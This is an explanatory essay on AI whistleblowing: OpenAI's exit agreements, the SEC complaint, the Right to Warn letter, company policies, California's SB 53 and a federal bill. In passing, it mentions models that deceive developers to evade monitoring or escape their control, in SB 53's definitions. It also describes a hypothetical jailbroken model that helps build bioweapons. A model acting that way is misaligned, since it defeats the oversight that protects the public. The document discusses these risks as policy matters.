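# Should AI insiders report safety concerns to regulators or to the press and public?

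## Who can receive a warning, and how the dispute began at OpenAI

A whistleblower is a current or former worker who discloses wrongdoing or danger at an organisation to someone who can act on it. At the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the most likely whistleblowers are researchers and engineers, who see test results and release decisions that outsiders do not. Bullock and Arnold (2025) argued in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the people who helped create a model are often the only ones able to identify its risks. They added that the United States mostly did not require alternatives to whistleblowing, such as safety tests before release or outside audits.

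Much of the disagreement is about who should receive a worker's disclosure. A fact has different effects depending on whether a board member, a prosecutor or a newspaper learns it, and the law treats these recipients differently. The question became public in May 2024, when a journalist reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was making departing staff choose between keeping their shares in the company and being free to criticise it.

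### Five possible recipients

A worker with a safety concern can take it to any of these:

- Managers or the board. They know the context and can stop a release the same day. They may also be the people whose decision worries the worker.
- A regulator or prosecutor. An agency can demand records and bring a case, but only under the laws it enforces.
- A legislature. Its members can question executives, hold hearings and write new law, though they are slow to do the last of these.
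- An independent expert body, for example an outside evaluator, an organisation that tests a company's models or reviews its safety practices. Its staff can judge whether a technical worry is sound, but they cannot compel the company to do anything.
- The press or the public. A news story reaches every other recipient at once. It also reaches competitors and hostile governments, and nobody can take it back.

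Workers rarely go to the press first. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, a reporter who has worked with many whistleblowers writes that almost all of them had first tried an official channel and failed. *AI Companies*, a campaign page by the non-profit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), cites similar evidence from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. In the SEC's 2021 report on its whistleblower programme, three-quarters of award recipients had first tried to raise the matter inside their organisations.

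Reporting internally first can lead to retaliation, which is dismissal, demotion, loss of equity or other punishment for a disclosure. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) cites research in which internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure alone doesn't show how risky internal reporting is, because if most people report internally first, most of the people whom companies punish will be internal reporters, even if each internal report is fairly safe.

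### Distinctions that the debate blurs

An anonymous whistleblower hides their name even from the recipient of the report. In confidential reporting, the worker goes to an authority that may know who they are but keeps the information, and usually their identity, from the public. The worker therefore has to trust the authority's discretion. Anonymity removes the need for that trust, but it makes follow-up questions harder and protects the worker poorly when only four or five people knew the fact in question.

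A nondisclosure agreement forbids sharing confidential information, while a nondisparagement agreement forbids criticism, even if it is based on public facts. Suppose a former employee tells an interviewer that a company released a model too early, relying only on the company's published test results. That would break a nondisparagement agreement but not a nondisclosure agreement, because the employee disclosed nothing confidential.

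A company that cancels its nondisparagement agreements can no longer use them to sue staff for criticising it, but it can still dismiss those staff. Most American technology workers are employed at will, so their employer can end the job without giving a reason. The employer may not punish a worker for a disclosure that the law protects, and whether the law protects it depends on what the worker disclosed and to whom.

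Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose own tests show that its new model can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, misdescribes the results in public and releases the model. An employee reports the results confidentially to a government agency, and the company fires the employee. Bullock and Arnold doubted that the employee would have any legal recourse under the law as of mid-2025, because it was unclear whether the company had broken a law. A California statute now addresses that gap, and a pending federal bill would also address it.

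### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, in the form of "units" in the company. Units vest over time, which means that after a set period they belong to the worker. The agreements put those vested units back at risk when the worker left:

1. The termination papers told leavers with vested units to sign a "release of claims" within 60 days in order to keep them. Hasnain quotes the sentence from documents that the news site Vox obtained.
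2. A release of claims is ordinarily a promise not to sue. This one came with nondisclosure and nondisparagement provisions, and the ban on criticism lasted for life.
3. The agreement was itself secret. A former employee who so much as acknowledged that it existed was in breach.
4. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which for many was probably worth millions of dollars.

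The last three points come from Kelsey Piper's report in Vox on 17 May 2024. Willison (2024) reproduced its central passage the same day. Because of the secrecy clause, people who had signed could not explain their silence, and colleagues still at the company could not learn from them what they would one day have to sign.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that he risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing. OpenAI has maintained that it never took vested equity from anyone.

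Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded the day after Piper's report. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* compares his statement with her findings. He conceded that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, said that OpenAI had never used it, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Four days later Vox published more documents. According to Business Insider, they included incorporation papers, signed by Altman on 10 April 2023, for the holding company that manages OpenAI's equity. Piper found several passages in these papers that gave the company almost unlimited discretion. Altman may have signed them without reading those passages, but his signature makes it harder to believe that he did not know. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told employees that the provision dated from 2019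 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier, which means some people at the company knew about it before the press did.

On 23 May OpenAI gave way, telling former employees in a message that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing most of them from their nondisparagement agreements. OpenAI also promised not to enforce nonsolicitation terms and to drop nondisparagement clauses from its standard departure papers, according to the CNBC report quoted in *OpenAI fallout*. Former employees still had to keep confidential information secret.

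Six days of press coverage undid terms that had stood for about five years, but only through one company's promise. Bullock and Arnold observe that the promise did not change the underlying law, and that any other AI company could still ask its staff to accept similar terms. Less than two weeks later, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the "Right to Warn" letter, which asked AI companies for more freedom to disclose risks.

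### The complaint to the SEC

Other insiders took the same contracts to the government. In June 2024 one or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint with the SEC, and on 1 July their lawyers wrote to its chair, Gary Gensler, asking for an investigation.

The lawyers objected to four features of the agreements. The nondisparagement clauses made no exception for telling the SEC about securities violations. Staff needed the company's consent to disclose confidential information to federal authorities. The agreements were confidential, so a worker could not lawfully show anyone the terms. Staff also had to waive the awards that the SEC pays when a whistleblower's information leads to a successful case. The waiver matters because an award can make up for a lost career. According to Bullock and Arnold, the SEC has paid more than $2.2 billion to more than 444 people since 2012.

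The complaint rested mainly on SEC Rule 21F-17. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) summarises the rule as forbidding companies to impede people from communicating with the agency about possible securities violations. Impeding that communication is itself the violation, so the contract can serve as the evidence, and the SEC does not have to find that it concealed a fraud.

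The SEC can still sanction a company that has agreed to rewrite its contract. In its first case of this kind, in 2015, it sanctioned the contractor KBR over a confidentiality statement, although KBR had agreed to fix the wording and to tell past signatories that they needed no permission to approach the government. In January 2024 J.P. Morgan's securities business agreed to pay $18 million over confidentiality terms that bound its clients. OpenAI's retreat in May therefore gave it no automatic defence, and the whistleblowers' lawyers emphasised this.

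No federal agency had the task of hearing from workers about dangerous AI models, but the SEC, a securities regulator, had a tested rule, a whistleblower office and a procedure for anonymous reports. In *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), the whistleblowers' law firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, presented the case as one about AI safety, arguing that the contracts kept employees from raising safety concerns with federal regulators. That argument is correct but limited. A victory would have removed a contractual barrier for workers who wanted to tell the SEC, say, that they thought OpenAI had misled investors about its testing, but it would not have given the SEC any authority to decide whether a model was safe to release.

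The whistleblowers' lawyers also sent Congress a copy of their letter of complaint to the SEC. The office of Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, gave it to The Washington Post. *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, from ABC News, reports that the office also gave it to the Associated Press. The letter was marked strictly confidential, but it reached the press within two weeks, without the whistleblowers' names.

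On 1 August, Grassley (2024) followed up with a letter telling Altman that the agreements might be stifling protected disclosures to regulators. He asked for answers to three questions by 15 August: whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, how many employees had asked since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities and whether the company had let them, and how many SEC investigations it had faced in that time. The second question tested whether the consent clause had ever operated in practice, although an answer of "none" could have meant either that nobody had anything to report or that nobody dared to ask.

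In The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*, the whistleblowers' lawyer Stephen Kohn said that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the newspaper could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation. The complaint also had an effect in Congress, where Grassley introduced a federal bill in 2025 to protect AI whistleblowers.

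### What the companies offer their own staff

OpenAI first responded to the demand for reporting channels by saying that it already had some. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) quotes the company's reply to the Right to Warn letter, which cited an anonymous "integrity hotline" and its Safety and Security Committee. Both are inside the company, whereas the signatories had also asked for an anonymous route to regulators and to an independent expert organisation. OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to use its contracts to bar disclosures to regulators.

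In October 2024 it became the first leading AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy, a three-page document in which OpenAI (2024) told staff to raise concerns "without fear of reprisal". Critics noted that reports went through the legal team, whose job is to defend the company. A 13-page revision followed in January 2026. Under it, OpenAI (2026) treats the five recipients as follows:

| Recipient | Position under OpenAI's policy of January 2026 |
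|---|---|
| Managers or the board | Encouraged. Staff can go to managers, the Compliance team or an anonymous Integrity Line; Compliance can pass safety concerns up to a board committee |
| Regulator or prosecutor | Allowed without telling OpenAI first; examples include the SEC and the California Attorney General |
| Legislature | Allowed on the same terms; the policy names Congress |
| Independent expert body | Not named |
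| Press or public | "Media leaks" count as misconduct; an appendix for the European Union notes that the law there may protect public disclosure in limited circumstances |

OpenAI's policy does not protect a researcher who takes confidential information to an outside evaluator without permission, however expert and discreet the evaluator is (fourth row). The policy defines outside authorities as government bodies, and it lists unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to any third party as misconduct. In announcing the revision, OpenAI (2026) distinguished raising concerns from revealing trade secrets (information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect). It forbids current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures.

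OpenAI also handles safety concerns differently from misconduct. A report of fraud or harassment can lead to an investigation, with interviews and findings. For an "AI Safety Concern," the Compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, which OpenAI says is not a formal investigation. This is somewhat reasonable because competent researchers disagree about risk in good faith. But if a worker thinks the right people have made a reckless decision, the team may only confirm that the right people made it.

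AIWI judged the revised policy the most comprehensive at any leading AI company and found that it addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations at least in part, but it found no appeal process. A more serious limitation is that a company's policy does not by itself create rights that workers can enforce in court, so OpenAI's promise not to retaliate protects workers most where a statute also prohibits retaliation.

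Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, followed in December 2025 with a narrower policy. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes an internal procedure for reporting suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. Other companies had published less. In the survey behind the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI said it had a policy but kept it private, and the Chinese company Z.ai preferred not to answer. In January 2026 AIWI still listed xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as having published nothing, so outsiders cannot check which recipients those companies accept.

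OpenAI has since begun to disclose some safety problems itself. In September 2026 it released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for disclosing cases in which its models behave in unexpected or concerning ways, along with six reports of such cases. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported that the framework came with a new internal process for raising safety issues. Because the scheme is voluntary, OpenAI still chooses what to release. When the company dismissed safety researchers that autumn, Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concluded that AI companies alone decide, for now, what the public learns about their safety incidents.

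## The arguments for going public as a last resort and for reporting in confidence

The 13 signatories of the letter of 4 June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, wanted workers as well as companies to have a say in what outsiders learn about the dangers of AI. Seven signed by name. Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had left OpenAI, Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda still worked there. The six anonymous signatories were four current and two former OpenAI employees. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

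Nanda, the only current employee to give his name, had no complaint. In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger Zvi quotes him explaining that any company trying to build human-level AI must earn public trust, and that a protected right to blow the whistle is a first step.

### The letter's premises and principles

The signatories' argument has four premises:

1. AI companies know a great deal that outsiders do not about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how serious the various risks are. They have only weak obligations to share some of this with governments, and none to share it with civil society.
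2. The companies have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight, so they will not all share the information voluntarily. Special corporate structures, such as control by a non-profit board, are not enough to change this.
3. Governments do not oversee the companies effectively, which leaves current and former employees among the few people who can hold them to account.
4. Ordinary whistleblower law focuses on illegal acts, and many of the risks involve nothing illegal. Confidentiality agreements meanwhile stop workers from raising concerns with anyone except the company that may be failing to deal with them.

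If these premises are true, staff need to be able to report to somebody outside the company, but that need not be the press. The third premise would also weaken if a competent regulator appeared, which the signatories accepted by limiting it to the period before effective oversight exists. Cortese, Hong and Lin (2025), in *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers*, thought this premise had become more true by August 2025, because the Trump administration had just announced plans to remove regulations that slowed AI. They concluded that insiders might soon be the only people left to expose the risks. But they also report that the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against stopping states from regulating AI, so some lawmakers were still interested in oversight.

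The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or take away vested equity because of such criticism.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
3. It will support open criticism and let current and former staff raise concerns with the public as well as with those three recipients, as long as they protect trade secrets.
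4. It will not retaliate against workers who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Zvi thought that the first three should be uncontroversial. Most of the argument has been about the fourth.

### When workers could go public

Under the fourth principle, the signatories accept that once a company has an adequate process for anonymous reports to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation, workers should use it first. Until then, workers keep the freedom to go to the public. A supporter of the letter and a supporter of confidential reporting could therefore agree that a worker at a company with a good process should start there. They would still disagree about what makes a process adequate, who decides that it has failed, and how much confidential detail a worker may then publish.

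On adequacy, the signatories named the recipients but did not specify how quickly they must respond or what powers they need.

The signatories also did not specify who decides that a process has failed. In practice the worker would decide, which alarmed Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI. In a public reply that Zvi quotes at length, he told the signatories that their policy would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose whatever they thought they should. Achiam agreed that whistleblower protections must exist in some form, but he thought a narrower request, for freedom to discuss risks without confidential material, would have been enough. Zvi considered "carte blanche" an exaggeration, but he too thought the fourth principle went too far.

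A more recent proposal would let courts check the worker's decision. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, suggest amendments to the pending federal bill of that name. They would protect a worker who goes public in any of three situations:

- The worker has reported internally or to an authority, and nobody has taken adequate action within a reasonable period.
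- The worker reasonably believes that there is an imminent and serious danger to public safety or health.
- The worker reasonably believes that reporting would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence.

Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, define a belief as reasonable if someone with similar expertise would have held it in the same circumstances. This test limits the worker's judgement, and it is uncomfortable for the worker, who may not find out whether the law protected them until a court rules, long after they have spoken.

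In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders distinguishes trade secrets from confidential information, which is much broader. He limits trade secrets to information about how a system works that another organisation could use to copy it. Confidential information includes internal discussions and safety systems that give the company no competitive advantage. A memo showing that managers had cut a safety test from three weeks to three days would be confidential, but a rival could not use it to copy the system. The letter's third principle explicitly protects trade secrets, while the fourth has no such exception and only asks workers to avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily.

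### Trade secrets and dangerous knowledge

Bullock and Arnold make the legal case for confidential reporting in the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. They argue that if a law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could hire a rival's engineer and obtain the rival's algorithms or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), while the law shielded the engineer. Companies would have less reason to invest in research if competitors could soon get the results. They therefore propose a government office or hotline that can handle sensitive reports securely, and add that this would reassure companies most if it were the only channel the law protected.

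*Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies exaggerate the conflict between whistleblowing and trade secrets. The finding that a model is dangerous may not be a trade secret, even if a training technique is, so a worker can often report the finding alone. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues also know of few whistleblowers who have harmed a company by revealing its trade secrets. In the cases they know of, the secrets were part of the wrongdoing, as at Theranos, whose blood-testing technology did not work.

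That record is weaker evidence than it seems, because the law already punishes people who publish trade secrets, and there might be more cases if the law protected them instead. But if a worker needs a trade secret to prove a concern, Wilson and colleagues would let the worker show it only to the authorities. They point out that American safety rules for hazardous chemicals already require employers to share trade secrets during accident investigations and compliance audits.

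Publication could also give a dangerous capability to people who would abuse it. Bullock and Arnold warn that criminals or foreign governments might reproduce what a whistleblower described, and Achiam said that disclosing confidential information from leading AI companies could be "outright dangerous", however good the motive. Unlike a leaked trade secret, which mainly hurts the company, a leaked recipe for a weapon endangers the people the whistleblower wanted to protect.

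Computer security researchers deal with this by publishing a warning without the details that an attacker would need. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, recommends something similar for AI. It says that general facts about a model's risks can be public, especially if researchers have demonstrated the same risks in other models, and that specific vulnerabilities should go first to the people who can fix them. This would work in many cases, but the worker would have to make a public claim without publishing the proof.

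### Who can check the claim

A company can deny a worker's public claim, and readers cannot tell who is right. An authority with legal powers can demand the test results, question staff and compare the answers with the worker's account. These checks also protect companies, since some accusations will be mistaken.

The authority needs staff who can understand the reports it receives, though, and Wilson and colleagues write that American agencies have very few qualified technical staff. Ganz and Koch want any agency that receives AI disclosures to have AI expertise or ready access to it. Bommasani and colleagues observe that citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to identify harms from a technology, and conclude that companies should often publish safety information instead of giving it only to officials. They are discussing what companies should have to disclose, so their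 argument supports leaks only indirectly, but it casts doubt on the idea that an agency is always a better judge than the public.

AIWI offers a service called Third Opinion, which lets workers ask independent experts questions anonymously and without revealing confidential information. A worker can use it to find out whether a concern is well founded before deciding whom to tell. However, the experts cannot assess evidence that the worker is not allowed to show them.

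Government AI safety institutes have expertise most agencies lack. Britain and the United States set up such institutes to test advanced models, and their staff could try to reproduce a dangerous result instead of relying on the company's account of it. But the institutes have depended heavily on developers' cooperation, and a company might share less with an institute that also took complaints from its employees.

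In one of the main American proposals, Bullock and Arnold wanted workers to report to the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, because the Biden administration had given it the job of collecting safety information from AI developers. They made this conditional on the Trump administration keeping those reporting requirements in some form, and Biden's executive order on AI is no longer in force. The European Union's AI Office already runs what Ganz and Koch describe as the world's first whistleblowing channel specialising in AI.

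The Commerce Department may get a similar role. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI Models Are Escaping Their Cages* describes the proposed AI Incident Reporting Act, under which developers of the most advanced models would have to tell the department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents within seven days. The department would have 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious incidents. The bill covers reports from companies, but it could also help whistleblowers. A company that hid a dangerous capability would be breaking the law, and ordinary whistleblower law is designed to protect workers who report illegal acts.

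### Reports that nobody acts on

Even an expert agency may do nothing, because it has no law to enforce or because its political leaders don't want a fight with an important industry. If the report is confidential, outsiders can't tell whether the agency is investigating it carefully or has forgotten it. Cortese and colleagues describe a Microsoft engineer who told the company's board and the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, that Microsoft's image generator was producing violent content alongside images of children. The company allegedly kept marketing the product without significant changes.

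Slow agencies can be almost as bad. When the Boeing whistleblower John Barnett complained of retaliation, the Labor Department's investigation took nearly four years, according to Wilson and colleagues. The investigation concerned his treatment, not the safety of the aircraft, but a worker deciding whom to tell will care about both. Boeing's whistleblowers also did not know about each other, so the company could dismiss their complaints one at a time. Ten more employees spoke publicly after another whistleblower, Joshua Dean, died in 2024. Publicity helps people with the same concern find each other. An agency could also make the connection if somebody there compares the reports.

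Ganz and Koch propose two remedies that do not involve publishing the disclosure itself. Agencies would have to acknowledge reports and give feedback by fixed deadlines, which the EU's whistleblowing directive sets at seven days for acknowledgement and three months for feedback. They would also publish anonymised figures on how many reports they received, how long each took and what the outcome was. These figures would expose an agency that ignored every report, but they probably wouldn't show that it had ignored one important report.

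Hilton defended the letter on the grounds that the public needs to know whether companies keep their promises. He gave the example of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its voluntary plan for managing severe risks from its models, which he considered well drafted. If commercial pressure left staff too little time to carry it out, they would know, but the public would not. Voters then could not judge whether voluntary commitments are enough or whether to demand regulation. The argument for telling the public that a company broke a promise is therefore a good one, and much stronger than the argument for disclosing how its models work.

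In a survey response quoted by Wilson and colleagues, one AI employee thought that anonymous disclosure to journalists might work best for urgent and significant concerns, but would have preferred a more structured channel. Another did not know of any government channel and believed that using one would have breached a confidentiality agreement. These two answers do not show how common either view is.

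### Whether colleagues would keep talking

Achiam also worried about the effect inside the companies. Their leaders had let staff discuss AI risk in public, even the risk of human extinction, and expected them in return to keep company information confidential. If safety researchers reserved the right to publish, he predicted, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings. The researchers would then be less likely to notice a danger.

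Amanda Askell, of Anthropic, disagreed. Colleagues had included her in discussions about launches, knowing she might delay a launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience shows that a researcher can object to a launch and still be welcome at meetings, but Achiam was worried about researchers who might take their objections to a newspaper.

Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and founded the outside evaluator METR, partly supports both sides. In comments that Zvi reproduces, she recalls wanting a reputation for keeping agreements so that AI companies could trust her with confidential information. She also says she and many other researchers had felt unable to share honest criticism of the companies beyond a small circle of trusted people. So the trust that Achiam wanted to preserve also kept legitimate criticism from the public.

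The signatories had a strategic reason to keep publication available. Zvi, drawing on Saunders and Ziegler, explains that they wanted companies to create a process workers would use, and that a company may not do so unless it faces consequences for failing to. The risk of leaks gives companies a reason to create one. Transformer describes a similar incentive from the company's side. Executives fear that staff will release trade secrets and call it whistleblowing, but a good internal channel makes worried staff less likely to take their documents elsewhere.

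Zvi accepted that a fallback was necessary. But he did not think any promise not to retaliate was credible, and he expected the threat of leaks to do a lot of damage. He preferred that workers break the rules only in an extreme case and accept the consequences, though he would spare them lawsuits and blacklisting. This is a lot to ask, since, as Gitau and colleagues point out, many workers at AI companies hold visas that depend on their employer, so being fired could also force them to leave the country.

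### Where advocacy groups stand

Groups that campaign for AI whistleblowers mostly agree on protecting reports to government, but disagree about protecting reports to the public. The National Whistleblower Center, an American non-profit, has made the pending federal bill a priority, and Smulison's *The Future of AI Regulation* sets out the center's position. Blueprint for Free Speech, writing about AIWI's campaign for published whistleblowing policies, considers regulators necessary where internal channels do not work.

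| Position | Recipients it would protect | Press or public |
|---|---|---|
| National Whistleblower Center, in Smulison | Supervisors with authority to act, regulators, law enforcement, the Attorney General and Congress | Outside the bill that the centre supports |
| Bullock and Arnold | People inside the company and government officials, ideally through a dedicated office or hotline | No protection in the federal bill, whose limits they call sensible |
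| Wilson and colleagues, for four non-profits | The employer and government bodies | No disclosure of trade secrets |
| Gitau and colleagues, for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment | The federal bill's recipients, plus state regulators and attorneys general | Protection if other channels fail or would be futile, or if the danger is imminent; none for classified information |

Abra Ganz and Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, co-wrote both of the last two proposals, and their position changed between June 2025 and July 2026. In the later one, they and their co-authors object that the federal bill makes workers choose between staying within official channels that are not working and going public without any protection. They also present protected public disclosure as an alternative to heavier regulation, arguing that companies could innovate freely if their staff could raise the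 alarm when a risk appeared. This argument is less convincing for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the company cannot recall it after the alarm is raised.

### A danger that is legal, urgent and hard to explain

The hardest case for both sides is a danger that breaks no law, leaves little time and can't be explained without confidential details. An example in Bullock and Arnold's guide comes close. A company's tests show that a model gives extremely effective help with making biological weapons after a little jailbreaking (using prompts that get around its safeguards), but the company decides to release it anyway. Suppose also that the release is five days away and that the only convincing evidence is the prompts and the model's answers.

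Publishing that evidence would be the worst option, because the answers might help someone make a weapon immediately, and anyone could use the prompts once the model was released. Yet the letter's fourth principle does not clearly rule out publication, since the worker needs the detail to prove the danger. Gitau and colleagues' proposed amendment would apparently protect it too, because they exclude only classified information. The worker could instead publish a warning without the evidence. That would be much safer, but the company would probably deny the warning, and journalists could not check it without seeing the dangerous material.

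A confidential report is a better way to deliver the proof. An agency with the right experts could run the prompts within a day. It would then have about four days before the release and no legal power to stop it. (The EU allows seven days just to acknowledge a report.) Officials could call the company or alert Congress, but the company could ignore them. If the law protected only confidential reports, the worker would have no protected option left.

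The worker could do better by giving the prompts to the agency and, if the agency cannot stop the release in time, telling the public that the danger exists without explaining how to reproduce it. The agency could confirm that it had obtained the same result, which would answer the company's denial without revealing the prompts. For this to work, the law would have to protect the public warning but not publication of the prompts, and the agency would have to be willing to speak. If the agency stayed silent, the public would need to hear from another credible source who had seen the evidence, such as an independent evaluator. The signatories included an independent expert organisation among their recipients, but OpenAI's policy still treats sharing confidential information with such an organisation without permission as misconduct.

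## Which recipients the law protects

The law determines which disclosures a company may punish, whatever the company's own policy forbids. The American laws and bills below protect workers who go to managers or to government, but not those who go to a newspaper. Gitau and colleagues concede that a law protecting direct disclosure to the public would be unprecedented in the United States. European Union law protects such disclosure under certain conditions.

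### The older American rules

Most leading AI developers are headquartered in California, so the Institute for Law & AI considers section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code the most important existing protection for their staff. It covers employees in every industry who report a violation of federal, state or local law to a government or law enforcement agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct it. It also covers testimony before a public body holding an inquiry. Employees are protected even if they were wrong about the violation, as long as they had reasonable cause to believe it occurred.

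Section 1102.5 also forbids company rules and policies that stop employees from making these reports. The Institute doubted that such wording would cover a nondisclosure agreement between a company and one person, because the agreement might not reflect a wider policy.

Section 1102.5 leaves a larger gap by not protecting employees who report a danger that involves no violation of law. Some other states do protect such reports. Illinois, for example, protects any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety.

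Since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given people immunity from lawsuits and prosecution for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It doesn't stop an employer from firing them. But because the immunity covers disclosures to lawyers, a worker who suspects a violation can show the documents to a lawyer before deciding whether to tell anyone else.

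### California's SB 53

California first tried to protect warnings about dangerous but lawful AI with SB 1047, a broad AI safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have protected workers who told the state Attorney General or Labor Commissioner that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the developer had obeyed every law. It also would have covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on such risks, and barred developers from using employment terms to silence them.

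Newsom signed its successor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It protects disclosures to four recipients:

- the state Attorney General, whose whistleblower hotline workers can use
- a federal authority
- a person with authority over the worker
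- another covered employee who has authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem

The worker must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things: that the developer has violated SB 53's own safety and transparency rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of these ways:

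- It gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Many serious harms fall outside this definition. In an article for OnLabor, the Harvard law student Ben Gantt imagines an employee who warned early that chatbots could make users emotionally dependent and contribute to psychotic episodes. He thinks SB 53 would probably not have protected that warning.

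SB 53 also limits whom it protects. A "covered employee" is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include deaths after someone steals a model's weights, and cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Someone who tests models for dangerous capabilities should qualify. A product engineer who sees the same test results probably would not, and a contractor would not. The engineer could still use section 1102.5 to report a violation of SB 53, but not a danger that breaks no law.

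An earlier draft of SB 53 covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers, which the Institute for Law & AI thought close to ideal. The legislature dropped these groups from the final text, lowered the casualty threshold from 100 people to 50, and extended the ban on silencing workers to cover contracts. A developer now violates SB 53 merely by entering into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected disclosure, much as a company can violate the SEC's Rule 21F-17 through its contracts alone.

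Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send the worker who made a report monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response. Directors and officers must see the disclosures and responses at least once a quarter, except any director or officer whom the worker has accused. This makes it harder for a middle manager to suppress a report, though the directors can still decide not to act on it.

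Reports to the Attorney General are largely confidential. California's public records law does not apply to them. The Attorney General can pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the disclosures the office has reviewed. SB 53 sets no deadline for answering a whistleblower, and the annual report need not show how long cases took.

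If a developer retaliates, the worker has to show only that the disclosure contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway. A judge can also block the punishment while the case continues, which could let a fired researcher return to work without waiting years for a final ruling.

### The federal bills

Congress has been considering a broader law, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), which would protect disclosures to the Attorney General, regulators, law enforcement agencies, and any member or committee of Congress. It would also protect disclosures to a supervisor, or to a colleague whom the worker reasonably believes can deal with the problem. It does not list reporters, watchdog groups or outside evaluators. This fits how the sponsors describe the problem. Senator Chris Coons's office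 complained in *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) that company agreements deter disclosures "to the federal government, including Congress", and Senator Chuck Grassley's office repeats the phrase in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors at any company, not only frontier developers. They could report:

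- a violation of federal law connected with developing or using AI
- a failure to respond appropriately when AI may endanger national security or the public's health or safety, as long as the danger is "substantial and specific"
- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology

There is no minimum death toll or dollar amount, and Gantt thinks the chatbot warning would qualify. Sayidali and colleagues say that federal whistleblower law has used the "substantial and specific" standard for decades, and that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe.

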